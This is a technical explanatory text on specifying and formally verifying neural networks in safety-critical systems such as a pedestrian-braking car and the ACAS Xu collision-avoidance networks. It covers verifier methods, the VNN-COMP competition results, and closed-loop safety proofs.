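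Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how missed detections affect driving. They replaced the perception part of a self-driving system with a program that made vehicles disappear from the system's view, and separately varied how often this happened and how long each gap lasted. In their simulations, the length of the gaps mattered much more for avoiding collisions than the share of frames in which a vehicle was detected.

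Salay and colleagues concede that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If 1 in 1,000 stopped cars were of this kind, those cars alone would raise the failure rate to ten times the calculated rate.

A requirement can apply to sequences of pictures instead of single pictures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Borg and colleagues require that in 99 per cent of five-picture sequences, the network miss each pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. A requirement on sequences is the right kind, but this one allows the network to miss a pedestrian in every picture of the other 1 per cent, so on its own it cannot guarantee that such complete misses are rarer than 1 sequence in 100. Borg and colleagues also require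 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres. They took that figure from an example in published guidance and checked it in trials, but did not derive it from a limit on accidents.

Even the word "miss" needs a definition. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) includes the question of whether one missed frame in the middle of a track should count, since it may not affect the driving. It also covers delay. If testers timestamp each output with the moment the camera took the picture, a network that reports a pedestrian half a second late scores as well as one that reports at once.

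### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

"Detect every pedestrian in the car's path" is a clear instruction to a person, but to check mechanically that a network meets it, engineers would need a rule that determines whether any given grid of pixel values shows a pedestrian. Such a rule would be a perfect pedestrian detector, so they would use it instead of the network. The National Academies committee raises the same difficulty about specifying that an image contains a car.

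Salay and colleagues write the correct answer as a mathematical function from sensor readings to boxes, so they can define an error exactly. But nobody can write that function out, and engineers know its value only for frames that people have labelled. The labellers must use their own judgement about a foot visible under a parked van or a face on a poster. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask what a system without an explicit specification can be verified against.

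Engineers have four main substitutes. An unsafe network can satisfy any one of them:

| Substitute | Example for the braking car | An unsafe network that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | A list of situations to handle, such as an adult crossing from the left at dusk in rain | One that fails in a situation missing from the list |
| Data requirements | At least 5,000 training pictures of people at dusk | One that trained on all the pictures and still misses people at dusk |
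| Error limit per scenario | At most 1 failure in 10,000 conflicts at dusk | One that always misses people in carnival costumes, who are rare enough to fit within the limit |
| Partial property | Changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1 per cent must not remove a box | One that never draws a box |

The National Academies committee suggests starting with the catalogue, which should divide the operational domain into an exhaustive set of scenarios. This is more realistic for a warehouse robot than for a car. Five kinds of light, four of weather, six of clothing, five distances and four degrees of concealment already make 2,400 combinations, and nobody can show that the list is complete, just as nobody can for a list of hazards. Salay and colleagues suggest using crash data to estimate how much is missing. An American catalogue of pre-crash situations accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported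 light-vehicle crashes, so engineers could treat the other 0.6 per cent as the uncovered part. This estimate is useful but probably too optimistic, because the American catalogue records how human drivers crash, and automated systems can fail in ways that human drivers don't. In Tempe, for example, Uber's system lost a pedestrian's history when the label it had given the pedestrian changed.

Setting a separate failure limit for each scenario prevents a good average from hiding a high failure rate in one of them. For example, a tenth of conflicts might happen at dusk, and a network might fail in 1 in 1,000 of those and never at other times. It would meet the overall limit of 1 in 10,000, but pedestrians at dusk would bear all the risk. The committee would set stricter limits where the harm is worse and collect training data to match those limits.

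The drawback is that every scenario needs its own test data. Salay and colleagues had 1,479 test frames of ordinary scenes but only 67 of crowded ones. The detector's miss rate was slightly lower in the crowded scenes, at 4.5 per cent against 5.2 per cent, but with so few frames the researchers had to allow for a true rate as high as 11 per cent. Crowded scenes made up 89 per cent of the calculated risk, mostly because of this shortage of test frames.

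The committee's main proposal for the learned component itself is to set requirements on its training data. In Finding 3-4, it concludes that engineers need to specify such components by the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" the data must show, and need new tools to do so. To choose the amount, a team can train on larger and larger samples, plot how accuracy improves, and extend the curve to the accuracy it wants. As an example of variability, Borg and colleagues require their pictures to cover pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, seen from every angle, at any pace from standing to running at 15 km/h, with some partly hidden.

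A team can check such requirements on training data by counting and measuring, which it cannot do with "detect every pedestrian". But meeting them does not establish what the network will do after training. Whether a team can meet them also depends on what data is available. Borg and colleagues, for example, required a fair balance of genders and ages, but every child in their simulator was a boy.

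Partial properties don't require a definition of a pedestrian, which is why formal proofs about networks have concentrated on stability under small changes. The National Academies committee objects that small changes to pixels often cannot represent the shifts that matter on the road, such as a change in the weather. Other partial properties concern time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a logic for writing them. One example requires that a car driving towards the system's own car in the current frame also appear in the previous one. Such a check can catch a detector whose boxes flicker, but it would pass one that never found the oncoming car, and long misses are more dangerous than brief ones.

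These weaknesses are a reason to combine the substitutes. For example, a network that never draws a box would exceed the error limits in the first test.

### Meeting the test and missing the intent

The system that recognised bears by the snow behind them shows how a component can pass verification but fail validation, because it satisfies its specification for the wrong reason. If a test set has 500 bears, 480 of them on snow, and 500 dogs, 480 of them on grass, a program that detects only snow would get 96 per cent right. Testing on pictures the network has never seen does not help if they come from the same collection, because snow predicts bears there too.

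Kroll and Berzins describe a worse case, in which studies claimed to identify criminals from their faces. The pictures of criminals were often mugshots, while the other pictures came from natural settings or the internet, so a program could separate the two groups by pose, clothing or background.

The braking car could have a similar problem. If most pedestrians in its training pictures are on zebra crossings, the network may come to depend on the stripes. It would then do worst with people who cross elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did. Engineers could also require that the miss rate not rise when the same people are shown on plain asphalt.

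The National Academies committee calls for such tests in Finding 3-6 and says they will need better test data and better ways to explain a network's outputs. An explanation that highlights the parts of a picture that led to the network's answer could reveal that it relied on the snow, even if nobody had suspected it. But people have to examine the explanations, and the committee considers current methods too laborious for large-scale use.

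Tests for false alarms have the same weakness. Borg and colleagues used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids to test how their system responds to objects that are not pedestrians. A network that can only distinguish people from geometric solids could pass this test and still brake for a statue. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data is particularly limiting for such examples.

### Has machine learning abandoned requirements?

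In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the belief that machine learning is a wholly new kind of software has led to a "widespread abandonment of traditional requirements engineering". They cite two earlier papers for this but give no figures. The National Academies committee seems to disagree, since it accepts training data as a component's specification, but it also reports that most machine learning work assumes somebody has already collected the data. A developer who starts with a finished data set skips the step of deciding what the data should contain, so the criticism is probably fair for much of the field.

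This criticism is less fair to people who work on safety. Borg and colleagues wrote a conventional requirements document, and reviewers from several organisations inspected it line by line. The reviewers found two missing requirements: the network must recognise pedestrians of any size, and it must recognise them whatever their appearance. Traditional requirements engineering therefore worked on a learned component. But this was a research project with a simulated car on an empty country road in clear daylight, so it is weak evidence about what manufacturers do.

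Data can be only part of the specification for a learned component. If it were the whole specification, the snow detector would have met it almost perfectly. Labelled pictures can define the correct answer for cases that nobody could describe in words, but they cannot set the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conflicts, or establish that half a second is too late or that a miss at 15 metres matters more than one at 80. People have to decide these things and write them down, as they would for any other component.

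Kroll and Berzins judge that systems built from data are harder to verify than systems built from explicit rules, but easier to validate, because the assumptions behind rules can be hard to see. For example, a reviewer who looks through the training pictures before anyone has trained a network may notice that none of them shows a wheelchair.

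## Proving properties of a neural network

A reviewer can find gaps in the training pictures but cannot tell from them what the trained network will do, and testing shows this only for the inputs tried. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, then use a program called a verifier to try to prove that the network's output f(x) is in Y for every x in X. The verifier should return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too imprecise.

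Nobody can define the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian, so X is usually the neighbourhood of a single picture. A network is locally robust at an input x*, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to x* and to every input x that satisfies

|xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ δ for every component i.

In a picture, the components are brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, and δ is often only one or two steps on that scale. But a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 brightness values, and if each can shift by up to two steps either way, the neighbourhood contains about 10⁵⁶⁷⁰ pictures to consider.

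A network that never draws a box is still locally robust, because its answer never changes. A proof of local robustness also covers only the neighbourhoods of pictures the engineers already had, not those of new pictures the car will take. Ordinary changes in the scene fall far outside these neighbourhoods. If the light fades by 20 per cent, a pixel at brightness 200 drops by 40 steps, which is 20 times a radius of two. The property therefore mostly concerns sensor noise and attackers who can alter pixels.

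### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z), called the ReLU, is very common in neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that y is never negative.

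The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which does not prove the property.

But y can't be −1. That would require h₁ = 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ = 1, which happens only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The interval method included −1 because it handled the two units separately, without accounting for the connection between them. It used a relaxation, which replaces the set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to calculate. If the larger set lies inside Y, all the possible outputs do too, and the proof is valid. Otherwise, the property may or may not hold, and the verifier has to answer "unknown".

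A tighter relaxation uses straight lines. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. The graph of h₂ bends, but between −1 and 1 it never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Then

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

This halves the error but still leaves the property unproved. The remaining trouble is the bend in h₂, and splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes it:

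- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.

That is a proof. The general procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, repeating until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. The choice of what to split on affects how tight the bounds can get. If the verifier cut the square of inputs into small squares of side d and used only intervals, it would get y ≥ −d along the edge where x₂ = 0. Smaller squares would bring the bound closer to 0 without ever reaching it.

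In this network, only h₂ needed splitting. Each further unit whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers are usable only because most of those cases never come up, since fixing the signs of a few units often lets the bounds settle the signs of many others.

### Exact search

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first well-known attempt to prove properties of networks of a realistic size. It builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets the search temporarily break the rule that connects them. The program then repairs broken pairs one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about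 a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, combines logical case-splitting with a specialised procedure for arithmetic. A related approach, mixed-integer programming, gives each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 or 1, one value for each side of the bend, and uses a general optimiser to solve the problem. Both approaches can be complete, meaning that with unlimited time they find every proof that exists. In a test on eight simple problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial optimiser, solved three, and the best of four general-purpose SMT solvers solved two.

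Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which places it among a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, each clause lists three statements, at least one of which must be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up these results for all the clauses, and some input makes the total equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. This concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not built out of logic puzzles, so it does not rule out a verifier that is fast on the networks engineers care about.

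### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified flight hardware. They had explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

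The researchers wrote ten properties and checked each on between one and 45 networks:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved on all 42 |
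| With the intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved on the 1 checked |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 checked |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted on the 1 checked |
| Consistent advice in other regions (three properties) | Each proved on the 1 checked |

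Computing time totalled about ten days. The last refutation exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the plan was to retrain the network. Testing in simulation had already found this defect, and the verifier confirmed it. The 35 refutations were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The fault in those cases was in the requirement rather than the networks, and a verifier cannot detect that.

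They also tested local robustness on one network at five arbitrary inputs. At one of these, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

ACAS Xu is now an easy case for verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of property and network, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The verifiers had 116 seconds for each combination, and the set included the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

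ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well. Each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a few inequalities, and the lookup table the network was trained to approximate supplies the right answers. A network that processes camera images has neither advantage. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only the network's advice, not whether aircraft that follow it stay apart.

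### Bounds made of straight lines

The fastest verifiers today mostly extend the straight-line calculation from the small network. This line of work began with a method called CROWN, which has roughly four steps:

1. Bound the value going into each ReLU unit.
2. For each unit whose sign is undecided, replace the bend with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it.
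3. Substitute backwards through the layers until the bound on the output is a linear expression in the inputs.
4. Find the lowest value of that expression by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative.

The two ends of the range determine the upper line. The lower line must pass through the origin, but any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts parameters, to make the final bound as tight as possible. β-CROWN also includes the conditions from each split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, in the same calculation. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, can process many cases at once on a graphics processor because nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming.

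On their own, steps 1 to 4 are sound but incomplete. They never prove a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one, as happened with the bound of −1/2. Adding branch and bound makes the method complete but introduces the doubling.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. Engineers use a classifier f to build another, g, which makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs f on them and returns the most common label. The noise on each brightness value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

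Suppose f gives the leading label to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then no alteration of the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the label that g returns. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

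With only two labels, the reason is fairly simple. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and altering the picture moves the cloud. The leading label loses its majority soonest if the boundary between the labels is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. If a share p_A of the cloud is on the leading label's side of such a boundary, the cloud's centre is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the boundary, and the label keeps its majority until the centre crosses it. The formula gives the same distance when p_B = 1 − p_A.

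Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. Suppose brightness is rescaled from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and f finds a pedestrian in all of 1,000 noisy copies. If p_A were below 0.993, this result would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. So with 99.9 per cent confidence, R is at least 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, but this is the smaller problem in meeting a target of one failure in 10,000 conflicts. Cutting the chance of a wrong certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, with the same 1,000 samples, only reduces the radius to about 0.51.

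The small size of the radius is more of a problem. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and an alteration of length 0.62 spread evenly over them changes each by less than half a step out of 255. But f has to recognise pedestrians through noise with a standard deviation of 64 steps. The guarantee also applies to g, so the car would have to run the vote while driving. With 30 pictures a second and 1,000 copies of each, that means 30,000 runs of the network every second. The advantage is that the method works for a network of any size, because it only runs f.

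### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, every year since 2020. The organisers run the teams' verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track had 16 benchmarks, or sets of related problems, in 2025. In 2026 there were 24, with 3,373 problems and 13 verifiers.

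α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to vibecheck, which settled 92 per cent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The total flatters the field somewhat. Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark, on classifying sentences, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. A deliberately minimal verifier that one of the organisers entered as a baseline settled 46 per cent. α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

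| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

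The difficulty depends roughly on how many units have no fixed sign across the input set, which depends on the property and the training as well as on the number of parameters. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Their attention mechanism multiplies varying quantities together, which straight lines approximate less well than a simple bend. The VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture, and changing one pixel leaves most units with a fixed sign.

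A verifier can also settle a problem by finding a counterexample, which shows that the property does not hold. For the traffic-sign networks, verifiers found only counterexamples and proved no properties. The better of the two larger networks recognises 96 per cent of German signs in ordinary tests.

Verifiers can prove more about networks that were trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues give figures for such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves local robustness. With a radius of 2 steps out of 255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 84 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66 per cent. With a radius of 8, a network of the same design had 57 and 35 per cent. The network with the wider guarantees made many more ordinary mistakes,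 which is a bad trade-off for a pedestrian detector unless somebody is likely to attack it.

One benchmark, which is close to the braking car example, uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known family of object detectors, on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The network proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, and the property is that at least one box still finds the object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the picture. This is almost the same as the partial property that a 1 per cent change in brightness must not remove a box. α,β-CROWN proved the benchmark's property for 66 of 72 problems, though a pedestrian 40 metres away would be indistinct in such a small picture.

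### When the verifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94 and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer attributed its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

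Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is the dangerous error for safety, and the organisers can catch one only if another verifier finds a real counterexample or they already know the answer. They therefore include one benchmark made from logic puzzles with known solutions, and another in which the designers hid counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss.

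Without such traps, a good score is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. A tool called SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool got every problem right on two benchmarks and was wrong twice on a third. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best verifier managed 123. That could be a real advance, but the result needs checking before anyone relies on it. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed most of the problems with counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

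Rounding is a subtler source of error. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which has limited precision, while the proofs concern exact real numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating point for speed, monitored the accumulated error, and conceded that this did not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can invalidate verifiers' guarantees.

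More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not fully solve this, because the network in the car rounds its numbers too. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on the precision of the arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. They added a unit that computes this sum to a network for reading handwritten digits, and used its output to trigger wrong answers. The network read 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other.

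Other versions relied on the order in which the computer adds numbers. One of them went from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent when it processed ten pictures at a time instead of one, on the same graphics processor with the same software. All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested caught that version, but all ten missed the precision attack and the hardest of the order-based attacks.

These networks are sabotage, and an engineer who trains a network in-house is unlikely to produce one by accident. For ordinary rounding, proving the property with some margin would probably be enough, for example that y is at least 0.001 instead of 0. A manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier has more reason to worry. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they suggest that one could work if the car's computer always added in the same order and the verifier followed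 that order and the same rounding rules. Another solution is to use networks with fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors have a known limit.

For bugs in the verifier itself, there is a better remedy. A verifier can write out its proof as a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks. As *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains, the certificate is a tree that records each split, with a list of numbers at the end of each branch showing that the case contains no counterexample. For the small network, the tree has one split and two branches:

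- For x₁ ≥ x₂, the numbers are 0 and 2. The checker multiplies x₁ ≥ 0 by 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 by 2, adds the results and gets 2x₂ ≥ 0, which is y ≥ 0.
- For x₁ < x₂, the numbers are 1 and 1. The same steps give x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, which is again y ≥ 0.

The checker does not rely on how the verifier found these numbers, so it would not matter if the verifier had bugs or if an AI had written it. If the numbers are fractions, the checker can do the arithmetic exactly. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one such list grows only in proportion to the size of the list and the constraints. *TorchLean* (2026) defines the network itself in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, where a checker recomputes the verifier's bounds before accepting them.

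The weak point is the size of the tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the length of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, although its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal. A certificate in exact arithmetic also covers only the network as defined mathematically, not as it runs on a computer, so it would not have stopped the sabotage that Szász and colleagues devised.

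### Do the methods scale?

The National Academies committee concludes that methods for certifying robustness do not scale to large, deep networks, and that engineers therefore have to rely on testing. It calls verification "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. For the state of the art, it cites the 2023 competition and a 2022 paper. It names three kinds of network as obstacles: small ones whose training did little to make them verifiable, medium-sized ones for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and large ones such as VGG16.

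The newest results have overtaken the committee's account of the second and third obstacles. α,β-CROWN settled 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 problems and 88.5 per cent of the TinyImageNet problems within 100 seconds each, after the designers had filtered out easy cases, and it settled every VGG16 problem. The first obstacle remains, as the results on transformers and traffic signs show. A committee writing today could say that the methods work on large networks when the change to the input is small enough or the network was trained with them in mind.

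The committee considers it infeasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the very large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This view is harder to fault, and nothing in the 2026 results is evidence against it. The sentence-classification benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into numbers, but the proofs cover only the 4,000-parameter network that comes after it.

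To cover changes such as different weather, the committee suggests training a second network to generate them and verifying the two networks together. This already works on a small scale. One benchmark joins an image generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. Nine verifiers settled all 60 problems. A proof like this covers every picture the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those pictures represent real runways. Researchers who use geometry instead can still handle only tiny changes. The benchmark for indoor robots includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

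The braking car's engineers could use these tools now if they accepted a small network. Checking 5,000 test pictures would take one machine at most about 17 days at the YOLO benchmark's limit of five minutes per problem, and the engineers would have to repeat the checks after every retraining. The checks could expose pictures in which a slight change in brightness makes the network miss a pedestrian. They would not measure how often the network misses pedestrians on the road, because each proof covers only slight changes to one test picture.

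## Proving the safety of the whole system

The proofs about ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, cover only the networks' advice. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how far one of them turns in the next second, what the network then advises from the new position, and so on until the danger has passed. Closed-loop verification covers this whole cycle, including both the controller and the physical system.

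Engineers first need a model of the physical system, a function f that gives the next state from the current state x and the controller's command π(x). Combining the model and the controller gives a single function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which advances the system by one time step. The verifier starts from a set X₀ of possible initial states and calculates the set X₁ of states reachable after one step, then X₂, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, the exact sets are generally intractable when the controller is a neural network. The verifier therefore calculates larger sets that are guaranteed to include every reachable state.

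Suppose the braking car used a second, small network to decide how hard to brake, and a verifier had proved that this network always slows the car by between 7 and 8 metres per second every second. In steps of half a second, the reachable sets would be:

| Time (seconds) | Speed (metres per second) | Distance to pedestrian (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 to 14 | 24 to 25 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 17.9 to 19.3 |
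| 1 | 5.5 to 7 | 13.5 to 15.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 10.9 to 13.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 to 13.6 |

The car always stops at least 10 metres short. But the range of distances has widened from 1 metre to 3.6 metres in two seconds. Some of that growth is real, and some arises because the calculation allows any braking value from 7 to 8 at every step, whereas the actual network outputs one value in each state.

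Such errors compound, which is why *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, describes step-by-step verifiers as limited to finite periods. In practice, these periods are short. In a friendly competition described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools tackled 12 problems. In one, a car must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front suddenly slows. The following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and its network receives the distance as a number rather than as a camera image. Two other problems run for 10 and 20 seconds. The computation required also grows steeply with the number of quantities needed to describe the state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) proposes working backwards as well as forwards to reduce this difficulty.

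A barrier certificate avoids the time limit. Engineers look for a boundary that the system can never cross, instead of following the system over time. If the braking car slows by at least 7 metres per second every second, it needs at most v²/14 metres to stop from speed v. Each metre it travels takes 1 metre off the distance to the pedestrian and at least 1 metre off v²/14. So if v²/14 is smaller than the distance when braking starts, it stays smaller until the car stops, however long that takes. A verifier for single networks then only has to prove that the network brakes at least that hard. *Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method that splits the proof in this way for aircraft collision avoidance.

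### Collisions in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied closed-loop verification to the ACAS Xu networks. They began with every state in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states from which the system's advice would lead to the collision. They set no time limit, and stopped only when no earlier states remained or when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active. If a chain of states reached back that far, the system would have been active for the whole approach and still failed to prevent the collision.

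To make it feasible, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network received them. They could then run the network on each grid point without analysing its internals. Their other assumptions all favoured the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The system's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and turns at exactly the advised rate with no delay.
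- The sensors are perfect.
- Only the states at one-second intervals count as collisions.

Even so, they could not prove the system safe. They made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions. They did prove the rounded version safe with tighter limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft.

The collisions are more informative than the proof. A collision-avoidance system has to handle an intruder that flies straight, so failing in that easy case is enough reason to reject this early prototype. The proof covers only a modified system and intruders that never turn. Katz and colleagues' earlier proofs about the networks' advice are still valid, but evidently they did not guarantee that the aircraft would stay apart.

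### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In the braking example, these are the equations of motion, the rule that the distance must stay above zero, and the program that calculates the table.

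A guarantee in their sense need not be a proof that failure is impossible. A proved upper limit on the probability of failure also counts. They grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. Their case, with one premise they leave mostly implicit, goes roughly like this:

1. AI in safety-critical uses should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, with a figure for the risk.
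2. Testing alone cannot supply that figure with enough confidence.
3. People can build a world model good enough for conclusions about the model to hold in reality.
4. People can state formally what counts as unsafe.
5. A verifier can show that the AI meets that statement in the model.
6. The machine in use is the one the proof describes.

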